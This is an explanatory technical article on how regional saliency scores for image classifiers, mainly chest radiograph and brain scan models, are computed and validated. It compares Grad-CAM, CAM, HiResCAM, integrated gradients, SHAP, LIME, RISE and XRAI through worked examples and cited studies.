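# Measuring saliency maps by region: how regional scores are computed, validated and used as evidence about image classifiers

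## What a regional saliency score is meant to show

A saliency map is a grid of numbers over an image, each showing how much of an image classifier's result is attributed to one location. Software usually displays the grid as a coloured heatmap on top of the image. A regional saliency score reduces the grid to one number. Researchers pick a region, such as the lungs in a chest radiograph or the tumour in a brain scan, add up the saliency inside it and, in the simplest version, divide by the total for the whole image. They usually offer the score as evidence that the classifier relies on the medically relevant part of the image and not on something incidental.

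### From radiograph to heatmap

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each category, or class, that it has learned from labelled examples. In the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained classifiers on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, labelled for 14 findings such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. One of them, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121, passes the radiograph through successive layers of small learned filters and outputs 14 class scores, one per finding.

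A class score, also called a logit, can be any real number. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a score z into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The researchers used NIH images held back from training to choose a threshold for each finding. The classifier flags the finding when the probability passes that threshold.

High accuracy does not show which parts of the image a classifier relies on. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. According to Chapagai and colleagues, shortcuts tied to one hospital or one way of taking the image are part of the reason classifiers often do worse elsewhere. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), another preprint,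 uses a public set of brain scans with a documented shortcut. Earlier research had shown that the type of tumour in these scans can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including cues that come from how a representative slice was chosen for each patient.

Saliency maps are the usual response to this worry. The most common method in medical work is Grad-CAM, which builds its map from one of the network's last internal layers, weighted by how strongly the class score responds to each part of that layer. Chapagai and colleagues use a DenseNet in which this layer is a 10 by 10 grid. The map therefore starts as 100 values, which software enlarges to the radiograph's 320 by 320 pixels, so each value spreads over a patch about 32 pixels wide.

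A region of interest is the set of pixels whose saliency is added up. Chapagai and colleagues drew theirs around each patient's lungs and heart. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), on children's radiographs, divides the heatmap into six lung zones: upper, middle and lower on each side. For the brain scans, the regions were tumours that radiologists had outlined. A region's mass share is the fraction of the map's total saliency that falls inside it. Large regions have a larger mass share than small ones even when saliency is spread evenly, so Chapagai and colleagues divide the mass share by the fraction of the image that the region covers. They call the result enrichment. If 80% of the saliency lies in a region that covers half the image, enrichment is 1.6; an even map scores 1.

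### Why researchers want a number

A single heatmap is only anecdotal evidence about a classifier. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a common habit of showing a few, possibly cherry-picked, examples that look reasonable. The habit has persisted. In the scoping review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, whose literature search ran to May 2026, only 4 of 32 studies evaluated their maps with a quantitative measure designed for that purpose. Studies can also draw large conclusions from inspecting maps. For example, *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a preprint on chest radiographs, applied seven explanation methods to images with confirmed findings and concluded from the maps that predictions rest on relevant anatomy and not on confounders in the dataset.

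A large evaluation produces too many saliency maps for a person to inspect. Chapagai and colleagues tested each of their classifiers on 303,768 decisions, where a decision is one radiograph paired with one finding. At ten seconds per map, a reader would need more than 800 hours per classifier and would have to apply the same standard throughout.

Colour can also make saliency maps misleading. If software scales each map separately, the highest value in every map gets the same shade. Two maps then look equally strong even where their values differ drastically, according to Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), who trained classifiers to detect damage in barley kernels. Their remedy, in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, is one common scale for the whole set. Within one map, a single extreme value can use up the colour range and make everything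 else look about equally important (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The "jet" scale, which runs from red for important pixels through green to blue, is one of the most common renderings, and its colours can interfere with those of the image underneath, according to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, object to rainbow-like scales in general because their uneven gradients distort the data.

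In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) showed physicians activation maps of spinal X-rays and found that the colour scheme affected how accurately they diagnosed fractures. Traditional colours did better than a "semantic" scheme that seemed more intuitive, so the more intuitive display is not always the more effective one.

A mass share avoids these problems. Multiplying every value in the map by ten changes neither the share nor the enrichment. But both measures discard the map's overall strength as well as its colours, so a faint map and an intense one with the same shape receive the same score.

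### Two claims and what lay behind them

Shahi and Bagale (2025), in the preprint *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, trained seven networks to detect pneumonia and concluded that the models "predominantly attend to clinically meaningful lung regions". They measured a mass share with two simplifications: they kept only the top 20% of Grad-CAM values, and they used a fixed, coarse lung area in place of each patient's own lungs. Using a subset of the test images, they reported each network's average share for bacterial and for viral pneumonia, 14 averages in all. Eleven of these are below 0.5, so in those cases most of the retained saliency lay outside the lung area, on average. These figures make "predominantly" hard to justify, although a share below one half can still amount to concentration if the lung area is small enough.

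Obaid, Odeh and colleagues (2026), in *Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions*, found that the Grad-CAM map lay mainly inside the mass in 29 of 34 mammograms. They took this to indicate that "the classifier focuses on the breast lesion rather than on background breast tissue". But the classifier only received images already cropped around the mass, which a separate network had located. Cropping removed most of the background, so there was little area outside the mass where saliency could appear. The high count is therefore little evidence of what the classifier would have used in the full image.

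Some papers make more careful claims about what saliency maps show. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026), a preprint on a network that estimates the pulse from video of a face, reports the share of saliency that falls on skin and treats it only as a measure of anatomical plausibility. To test what the network relies on, it separately blanks out groups of pixels and records how far the estimated pulse wave changes. *EffAtt-LungNet* shows heatmaps for microscope images of lung tissue, computes no regional scores, and states that the heatmaps do not establish which features the model uses.

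### Four questions, one number

A mass share measures how much of a map's saliency lies inside an outlined region. The measurement is exact for a given map and outline, but it describes only the map.

Researchers often also want to know whether that place agrees with an expert's judgement. They compare it with a reference mask, a region they treat as correct, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The degree of match is called localisation agreement. The formula may stay the same. For example, a mass share computed inside a reference mask is called relevance mass accuracy. Chapagai and colleagues used a cruder measure, whether the highest point of the map falls inside the mask. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the DenseNet maps passed this test in 57.5% of cases, and radiologists who marked one representative point for each finding passed in 88.8%.

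An expert's outline shows what the expert considers relevant, which may not be what the classifier uses. Even what the expert considers relevant can be hard to pin down. Tětková and colleagues describe barley kernels that have lost part of their husk, where an annotator could mark either the bare patch or its border. They also describe diseased kernels about which an expert can say only that the whole grain looks unhealthy.

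Faithfulness concerns whether the classifier's output depends on the highlighted region. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a preprint on breast scans, defines it strictly, saying that an explanation should identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Adding up the values in a finished map cannot establish this. It requires changing the image, running the classifier again and checking how the output changes.

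A saliency map can give a high score to the expected region even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose that a classifier flags a collapsed lung whenever it finds a chest tube, because patients with collapsed lungs in its training data often had one. Since the tube lies in the chest, saliency on it would give the thoracic region a high share, and the map might even be faithful. But the classifier would miss collapsed lungs in patients who had not yet been treated.

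Akter and colleagues measured both localisation agreement and faithfulness on 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients, each with one of three tumour types. They trained one network normally and another with an added objective that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map moves with the image under flips and crops. They did not use the tumour outlines in training. With the added objective, the share of the map's mass inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%, and the share of cases in which the map's highest point fell on the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Both scores measure localisation agreement, so these gains do not by themselves show that the maps became more faithful.

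Three tests that alter the image gave mixed results. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with the most salient, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The area was 0.36 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the other, which is worse. The insertion test restores pixels to a baseline image in the same order, so a larger area is better. It was 0.73 for the ordinary network and 0.78 for the other. A third test, which removes patches instead of pixels, gave 0.57 for both.

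This is a small experiment, with one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, and the differences in deletion and insertion are no larger than the variation between its five data splits. It shows that localisation agreement can rise by more than half while the evidence on faithfulness stays mixed, so faithfulness cannot be inferred from localisation agreement, but it does not show that faithfulness fell. The tests that alter the image are not conclusive either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that their results depend on how large the altered patches are, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

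Hospitals have a more practical need to know whether a regional score can help separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Between 47% and 64% of the DenseNet's flags were false, depending on the site, so a warning of likely errors would be useful. Obaid and colleagues propose sending a case to a radiologist when the peak of the map lies outside the mass. In their sample, the map was scattered for the one cancer that the classifier missed. But the classifier also called two benign masses malignant, and by the paper's count the maps for those two lay at least partly on the mass, so this rule could easily have missed them. Chapagai and colleagues found the same difficulty on a far larger scale, where the maps for wrong flags were usually as concentrated on the chest as those for correct ones. They suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, which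 lies in the chest just as real disease does.

### The chain of choices

Researchers make six choices when they produce and validate a regional saliency score, and each can go wrong. They first choose how to make the map, including the explanation method, the network layer, the class score and whether negative values count. If the map misrepresents the classifier, no later step can correct it. They then choose the region, which may follow each patient's anatomy or be a fixed box, and a generous outline can get a high share of the saliency through size alone. The third choice is the statistic. Two reasonable statistics can disagree, since a map can have most of its saliency inside the lungs and its single highest point outside them. The fourth is the threshold, such as the top 20% used by Shahi and Bagale, which discards part of the map before the sum. Thresholding can therefore change the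 share even when the classifier and image stay the same. The fifth is how to average the scores, because an average over many images can stay steady while the scores for individual findings or hospitals move in opposite directions. The sixth is how to validate the score. Comparing the map with an expert's outline tests localisation agreement, altering the image tests faithfulness, and planting a cue tests whether the map finds evidence at a known place. Comparing scores with a record of right and wrong predictions tests whether the score is useful as a warning.

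## What the saliency map measures before any region is drawn

The meaning of a regional score depends on what the individual values in the map represent. When class activation mapping (CAM) is used with one common type of network, the values are contributions that add up exactly to the class score. Most published maps come from other methods or networks, or omit negative values, so their sums mean something else.

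### A map that adds up to the class score

The last block of the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained outputs 1,024 feature maps, each a 10 by 10 grid showing how strongly one learned feature appears at each location. The network averages each feature map over its 100 locations, a step known as global average pooling. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias.

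Let A_k(u) be the value of feature map k at location u, w_k the weight of that feature for the class, b the bias, and HW the number of locations (height times width). The class score z is then

z = b + Σ_k w_k × [(1/HW) Σ_u A_k(u)]

CAM uses the same numbers in a different order. It applies the weights at each location, before any averaging:

M(u) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u)

Since both steps are only multiplication and addition, the order makes no difference to the total. Adding M over all locations gives

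Σ_u M(u) = HW × (z − b)

Chapagai and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues, who introduced CAM in 2016, had already noted this property. Each location adds M(u)/HW to the class score, and a region adds the sum over its locations. Dividing a region's sum by the sum over the whole map gives the region's exact share of the class score minus the bias. The share doesn't apply to the probability, because the logistic function that converts the score to a probability is not linear.

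The identity also limits what the map can add. Chapagai and colleagues point out that such a map rearranges in space the same evidence that the score sums, so it is not independent evidence about the decision. It does show where that evidence lies.

Suppose a network has only four locations, with values of +6 and −4 in region A and +2 and 0 in region B. The map sums to 4, so the score minus the bias is 4/4 = 1. Each region sums to 2 and so contributes half of this difference.

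### What Grad-CAM does with negative values

Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks with other endings. It replaces the weight w_k with an average of gradients, where a gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one value in a feature map changes:

α_k = (1/HW) Σ_u ∂z/∂A_k(u)

The map is then max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(u)), so any location with a negative total becomes zero. In a network with global average pooling and a linear layer, raising feature k by one unit at any location changes the score by w_k/HW. Because the gradient is the same everywhere, averaging it changes nothing, and Grad-CAM equals the positive part of CAM divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two calculations differed by at most 0.0000153, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

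Dividing by HW has no effect on a mass share, but dropping the negative values does. In the example, region A keeps its +6 and loses its −4, so it now holds 6 of 8 units, or 75%. Other common treatments of sign give further answers for the same map:

| Treatment of the values | Region A | Region B | Share in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Keep only positive values | 6 | 2 | 75% |
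| Ignore the signs | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Square the values | 52 | 4 | 93% |

Only the 50% is a share of the class score. The 75% is a share of the evidence in favour of the class, and is reasonable to report under that name. In the last two rows, evidence against the class counts as the same kind of importance as evidence for it.

Signed shares have a practical drawback. If the −4 in region A were −7, the map would sum to 1, and the shares would be −100% for A and 200% for B. At −8 the map would sum to 0, so the score would equal the bias and the shares would be undefined. Positive values always give a percentage between 0 and 100, which is probably part of their appeal. But Grad-CAM's share stays at 75% in all three cases, while the score minus the bias falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.

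In the preprint *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) propose a score that averages the fraction of positive saliency inside a reference mask and the fraction of negative saliency outside it. With region A as the mask, the example gives 75% and 0%, for a score of 0.375. The score assumes that evidence against the class belongs outside the mask, but part of a real lesion may look healthy. It also puts methods on different scales, because a map without negative values can reach at most 0.5, which is about what a random signed map would score. In their experiments, three gradient methods with signed values stayed close to 0.5 on all three datasets, so the score did little to distinguish them.

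### Where the exact result stops

The identity holds only for networks that end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Draelos and Carin (2020) report in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that the ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families all end this way. Some networks skip the pooling and connect every location of every feature map directly to the class score, each with its own weight. Grad-CAM still averages those weights over the whole grid, so it can highlight locations that the network did not use.

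Suppose a classifier has one feature map with two locations, where the feature values are 2 and 6 and the weights are 1 and 0. The first location contributes 2 × 1 = 2, which is the whole score above the bias, and the second contributes nothing. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and produces a map with the values 1 and 3, so 75% of the saliency falls on the location with zero weight.

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each feature value by the gradient at the same location and then adds up the features:

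HiResCAM(u) = Σ_k [∂z/∂A_k(u)] × A_k(u)

In the two-location case this gives 2 and 0. For any network that ends in a single linear layer, with or without pooling, applying the method at the last convolutional layer gives the exact contribution of each location. With pooling, HiResCAM and CAM agree up to a constant factor. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to give exact contributions.

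Draelos and Carin trained a ResNet and a DenseNet, both altered to end in a linear layer without pooling, on everyday photographs. The average distance between the Grad-CAM maps and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because the true contributions are defined here as its map. The distances confirm that Grad-CAM departs from the calculation in real networks, but they do not measure how much a regional share would change.

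Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair for the same network and image, without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map, the less exact of the two, to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects. A higher regional score can therefore come from the method's smoothing rather than from the network.

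The error can also go the other way. In two examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs. The low share of Grad-CAM saliency inside the lungs would have suggested a shortcut that may not exist. These examples were selected, so they show that the mistake occurs but not how often.

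The amount of averaging can also fall between that of HiResCAM and that of Grad-CAM. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau studied networks that label every pixel of an image, where a user may want to explain only one corner of the result. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single coefficient, so a feature has the same weight in that corner as everywhere else. Their method instead pools the gradients over small windows. A window of one location reproduces HiResCAM, and a window as large as the feature map reproduces Grad-CAM. They compared the maps mainly by eye and let the user choose the window size and network layer.

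### From grid locations to pixels

Even where CAM gives the exact amount that each grid location adds to the score, it does not identify the pixels that produced that amount. The value at a grid location depends on a patch of the image called the receptive field, which widens with each further layer of filters. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters draw on 5 by 5 pixels, and in a network with more than a hundred layers the patch can cover the whole image. A metal marker in the corner of a radiograph can therefore change feature values near the centre of the grid.

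Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map and lay it over the image because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That is a fair reason to expect rough alignment, but each value in the map can also depend on pixels outside the area it covers.

Enlargement also adds pixels without adding detail. For a 224 by 224 image, the grid is usually 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. In one of the datasets that Cedro and Chlebus used, the outlined areas of collapsed lung averaged 709 pixels at this image size, less than a single cell. Interpolation between neighbouring cells makes the map look smoother than the grid of calculated values, and spreads saliency across the borders of small regions.

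The order in which software interpolates and removes negative values also matters. Halfway between cells of +6 and −4, linear interpolation gives +1. If the software first sets the −4 to zero, interpolation gives +3. Two programs that both set negative values to zero can therefore produce different totals near a region's edge.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, break the link in another way. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. A mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from every other token. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns an image into 400 patch tokens and one class token. It computes the class score from the class token alone, so there is no pooled grid of features to divide up.

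Researchers still apply Grad-CAM to transformers by treating the patch tokens as a grid, but they must choose which layer's tokens to use. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens entering the attention layer of the last block, while Cedro and Chlebus used a later normalisation layer, so their Grad-CAM maps were calculated differently. On the chest radiographs, the transformer's maps were also spread almost evenly across the anatomy. Median enrichment, which is 1 for an even map, lay between 0.98 and 1.21 for flagged findings, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 for the DenseNet. The researchers judged Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer and used two other methods, LIME and SHAP, as their reference.

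### Gradients, baselines and masks

The oldest gradient method skips the feature maps and calculates how the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. The gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. If the score were 3x₁ + 1x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the gradients would be 3 and 1, but the first input would contribute 0 and the second 5. Summing the gradients in a region therefore does not give that region's share of the score.

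Integrated gradients restores an exact total. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x, collecting the gradients on the way. The attribution of pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions over all pixels sum to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, so a signed regional sum is again an exact share, here of the difference between the two scores. The choice of baseline affects which regions can receive attribution. The first factor in each attribution is the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel receives nothing when the baseline is black. A black baseline can therefore understate the importance of the free air around a collapsed lung, which appears dark on a radiograph.

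SHAP, which is based on game theory, defines a feature's contribution as the average change in the output when that feature joins each possible combination of the others. Images have too many combinations to try, so researchers estimate this average. Chapagai and colleagues used a method that resembles integrated gradients with many baselines, drawn from 50 other radiographs. The full signed map then adds up to approximately the output for the image minus the average output for those radiographs. They kept only the positive values, so their regional totals are not shares of that difference.

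LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it needs no gradients. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches remain visible. A patch's weight in the linear model is its saliency. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered images per explanation and filled hidden patches with zeros. The weights describe the linear model, which may fit the classifier badly. If software copies a patch's weight to every pixel in it, large patches count for more in a regional sum.

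A method called RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel, in effect, the classifier's average confidence when that pixel was visible. In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) describes how this credits the wrong places. When a relevant and an irrelevant cell are visible together, both receive the resulting confidence. In a test image with a dog and a cat, an empty cell gained saliency for "dog" as masks left more of the image visible. The cell with the cat did not, because the classifier's probabilities had to add up to one, so showing the cat lowered the probability of "dog".

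Subtracting the lowest value from every cell before summing can greatly change a regional score. Suppose a mask has 49 cells, each visible with probability 0.5, and the classifier's confidence is 1 when one particular cell is visible and 0 otherwise. That cell receives a value of 1. Every other cell receives 0.5, because the relevant cell is visible in half of the masks that show the other cell. The relevant cell then holds 1/(1 + 48 × 0.5) = 4% of the saliency, although the output depends on nothing else. If the software subtracts the lowest value first, the same cell holds 100%.

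Sakowicz writes that the misattribution shrinks as the number of masks grows. More masks reduce the random variation between cells, but in this calculation the 0.5 remains regardless of their number. The thesis also describes a separate problem that depends on where the masks fall. In a photograph of several goldfish, a cell border through the most recognisable fish lowered that fish's saliency, and another fish became the most salient object in the map.

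### How far the methods disagree

Chapagai and colleagues calculated the same regional statistic, enrichment in the chest, from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps of the same flagged findings, using up to 500 radiographs from each of three sites. They compared the methods by rank correlation, where 1 means that two methods put the findings in the same order, from least to most concentrated on the chest, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

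| Network | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.657 to 0.792 |
| DenseNet-121 | LIME with Grad-CAM or SHAP | 0.063 to 0.454 |
| Vision transformer | LIME and SHAP | 0.508 to 0.615 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM with LIME or SHAP | 0.079 to 0.222 |

The classifier, the images and the regions were identical in each comparison, so the differences come from the explanation methods. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME and SHAP both rely on random samples, and some is expected because the methods measure different quantities. Replacing Grad-CAM with LIME would substantially change a list of the radiographs with the least saliency on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP agree fairly well on the DenseNet, but this does not prove that either is accurate, because in this study both calculate their values from gradients and could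 share an error.

### Replacing the learned weights

If a map reflects what a classifier has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Draelos and Carin report that several other methods failed. Guided Backpropagation, for example, produced convincing maps even for networks with random weights. Nie and colleagues separately showed that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

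If a saliency map stays much the same after everything the network learned is removed, a high regional score for the lungs may only mean that the lungs contain many visible edges.

Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on 200 radiographs. They replaced the weights of the final layer with random values, then those of the last block as well, and compared the new Grad-CAM maps with the originals. The average rank correlations were 0.030 and −0.006 for the DenseNet and −0.125 and 0.154 for the transformer, so both networks passed. The DenseNet result is not surprising, because its map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and random weights in the final layer mix those maps in arbitrary proportions.

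Passing the test shows that the map depends on the learned weights, but not that it represents their effect correctly. Grad-CAM passes because it uses an average of the weights, which depends on them, but it can put saliency on locations where the weight is zero. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also passed, although their regional scores barely agreed with those from LIME and SHAP.

Cedro and Chlebus used a variant that randomised the weights of ten layers chosen at random, and found moderate to high changes in the maps from all five of their explanation methods. They also scrambled the pixels of pet photographs. The maps from most of the gradient methods changed little, even though scrambling destroys every recognisable shape. Scrambled photographs are unlike anything the networks saw in training, so it is hard to say what a correct map of one would look like. But the two results suggest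 that a map can depend strongly on a network's weights and only weakly on how the image's pixels are arranged.

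## Drawing regions and summing the map over them

A regional score combines a saliency map with a region from a separate source, and the map and the region each have their own errors. The score also depends on the choice of statistic, since a lesion can have the smallest share of a map's saliency of any region but the highest average per pixel.

### Where regions come from

The most direct source of regions is an expert, such as a radiologist, who can trace the border of a lesion or, more quickly, draw a box around it. The radiographs that Chapagai and colleagues used come with 827 outlines from Stanford, 1,660 boxes from two hospitals in Hanoi and 191 boxes from the NIH. A box almost always includes tissue outside the finding. An upright ellipse, for example, fills 79% of the smallest box around it, so a map that is even across the box and zero elsewhere would score 100% on the box and 79%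 on the ellipse. Some findings have several boxes. Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for mednet.engine.classify.saliency.interpretability*, part of an open-source library for classifying medical images, merges them into one region, so a pixel in two boxes counts once.

Nobody is going to outline the lungs by hand in 25,554 radiographs, the number in the three test sets. Chapagai and colleagues used HybridGNet, a segmentation network that places landmarks along the outlines of the lungs and heart. They then built one thoracic region from the outlines in three steps:

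1. They took the convex hull of the lungs and heart, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them.
2. They extended the hull downwards with two points at the outer limits of the lungs, 4% of the image height below the lowest lung pixel. This takes in the recesses at the outer lower corners of the chest, where fluid collects and where a plain hull would cut across.
3. They widened the result on all sides by 2.5% of the image size, or 8 pixels.

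The region contains nearly all the annotated disease. On average, it includes 99.0% of the pixels in the Stanford outlines, 98.0% of those in the Hanoi boxes and 96.3% of those in the NIH boxes, some of which extend over the chest wall. But it also contains the heart, much of the spine and any tube or wire that crosses them, so saliency on the spine raises the score for a lung finding as much as saliency on the lesion does.

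Automatic outlines need checks. For the NIH images, Chapagai and colleagues took outlines from a public database and discarded those with an estimated Dice score below 0.7, which left 98.8%. (The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas.) For the other hospitals, they ran HybridGNet themselves and required both lungs and the heart to be present, the lungs to lie side by side, and the lungs to cover between 10% and 70% of the image. All but one of 3,720 radiographs passed. These rules catch gross failures but not a border that is a few pixels off. The new lung outlines also matched those in the database, with average Dice scores of at least 0.995, but this only shows that the researchers ran the network correctly. It doesn't show that the outlines are accurate, because HybridGNet had produced the database outlines too.

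A cruder approach separates the body from the background by brightness. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, a workshop paper on children's chest radiographs, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used Otsu's method, which picks the brightness cutoff that best splits an image into a dark and a bright group of pixels. They treated the largest connected bright area as the body and measured the share of absolute SHAP saliency that fell outside it. This share averaged 17.0% for radiographs the classifier predicted to be normal and 34.5% for those it predicted to show pneumonia.

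The second figure suggests a shortcut near the edge of the image, but real signs of pneumonia could also raise it. Air-filled lungs are dark on a radiograph, and the paper's definition of the body has no step that fills in dark areas, so parts of the lungs may count as outside the body. The paper also does not give the area outside the mask, so readers cannot tell how much saliency an even map would put there. Vangala and colleagues present the figures as descriptive and do not claim that they show whether the model is clinically valid.

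For brain scans, researchers can take regions from an atlas, a template brain in which every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) has an anatomical label. Software warps each scan to fit the template, or the template to fit the scan, so that the same labels apply to everyone. An atlas suits problems like the one in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019), where a network classifies Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the voxels.

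Atlas regions differ greatly in size. The hippocampus, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, is tiny compared with the frontal lobe, so its total saliency can be small even where its density, the total per voxel, is high. Studies that compare patients with healthy people can use a third measure, sometimes called gain, which is the region's average total in patients divided by its average total in healthy people. If these totals are 6 and 2, the gain is 3, whatever the region's size. Gain is unstable when the total for healthy people is close to zero. Brains shrunken by Alzheimer's are also harder to fit to an atlas template, so border errors may be larger in patients than in healthy people, and a difference between the groups may partly result from these errors.

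Open-vocabulary segmentation models, a newer option, take a word or phrase, such as "dog" or "watermark", and return the pixels that match it. Researchers can use them to measure saliency on things that nobody annotated, including suspected shortcuts. But they have to name each object, and saliency on anything they don't name ends up in an unlabelled remainder. Two phrases can also return some of the same pixels, so the regions' shares of saliency can add up to more than 100%. A model trained mainly on everyday photographs may outline medical structures badly.

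### Growing regions from the map

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) used the saliency map to choose among segments of the image, rather than measuring the map over regions already chosen. They did this because sums over regions can be more reliable than the values of single pixels, which they demonstrated with functions of just two pixels. Each function peaks at 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127 and drops sharply if either one changes. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes assigned one of them zero, because the method also depends on how the function behaves far from the peak. The sum over the two pixels was correct in every case.

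XRAI works as follows:

1. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It does this six times, at settings from fine to coarse, and the software ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels. Segments from different settings overlap heavily.
2. The software widens each segment by 5 pixels. Segment borders tend to follow edges in the image, and the widening puts each edge inside the segments on both sides of it.
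3. The software calculates integrated gradients from two baselines, one black and one white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, so very dark and very bright pixels are not at a disadvantage.
4. Starting from an empty mask, the software calculates a gain for each segment (unrelated to the gain between patients and healthy people). This is the sum of the attributions over the segment's pixels that are not yet in the mask, divided by the number of those pixels. The segment with the highest gain joins the mask. The software then recalculates the gains and repeats the step until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

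The order in which the segments join is the ranking of their importance. Suppose that segment A has 10 pixels with a total of 30, B has 40 pixels with a total of 80, and C has 20 pixels with a total of 36. The gains are 3, 2 and 1.8, so A joins first. If A lies entirely within B, B now has only 30 new pixels with a total of 50, and its gain falls to 1.67. C joins next. (The paper's reported results use a variant that scores each segment together with the existing mask.)

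Kapishnikov and colleagues found that XRAI outlined objects in photographs better than Grad-CAM did. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra pixels, was 0.786, compared with 0.715 for Grad-CAM. The researchers also blurred images, sharpened the most salient areas first and tracked how often the network recognised the object. The two methods were practically equal in this test on a ResNet-50, with areas under the curve of 0.728 and 0.727. Much of XRAI's advantage in outlining objects may therefore come from the segmentation, which follows object borders regardless of what the network has learned.

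A region grown from a map is also a poor test of that map. Suppose a meaningless map has 100 segments whose enrichment varies randomly, with a roughly normal distribution, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest enrichment among the 100 will be about 1.5 by chance alone. A fair test needs a region chosen before anyone looks at the map.

### When the border is in the wrong place

Small errors in a region's border matter most for maps that concentrate saliency along edges. When Kapishnikov and colleagues calculated plain gradients for the class "cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the gradients highlighted both animals, working much like an edge detector regardless of the class.

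Suppose a lesion is a square of 20 by 20 pixels and all the saliency lies evenly on its outermost ring of 76 pixels. With a perfect mask, the mass share is 100%. If the mask is one pixel too small on every side, it still covers 81% of the lesion, but the share drops to zero. If the mask is the right size but one pixel too far to the right, the share is 74%. If the saliency were spread evenly over the whole lesion, the same two errors would reduce the share only to 81% and 95%.

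A mask that is one pixel too large still contains 100% of the saliency, so it makes sense to widen regions slightly. But a larger region has lower enrichment for the same saliency, by 17% in this case. Also, if the software widens neighbouring regions such as the heart and the lungs, the strip along their common border counts towards both. A simple check is to move the border a few pixels in and out and see whether the conclusion changes.

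### Totals, averages and enrichment

Let L(u) be the saliency at pixel u, with no negative values. Let R be the region, Ω the whole image, and |R| and |Ω| their numbers of pixels. The three basic statistics are:

mass share = Σ_{u in R} L(u) / Σ_{u in Ω} L(u)

regional mean = Σ_{u in R} L(u) / |R|

enrichment = mass share / (|R| / |Ω|)

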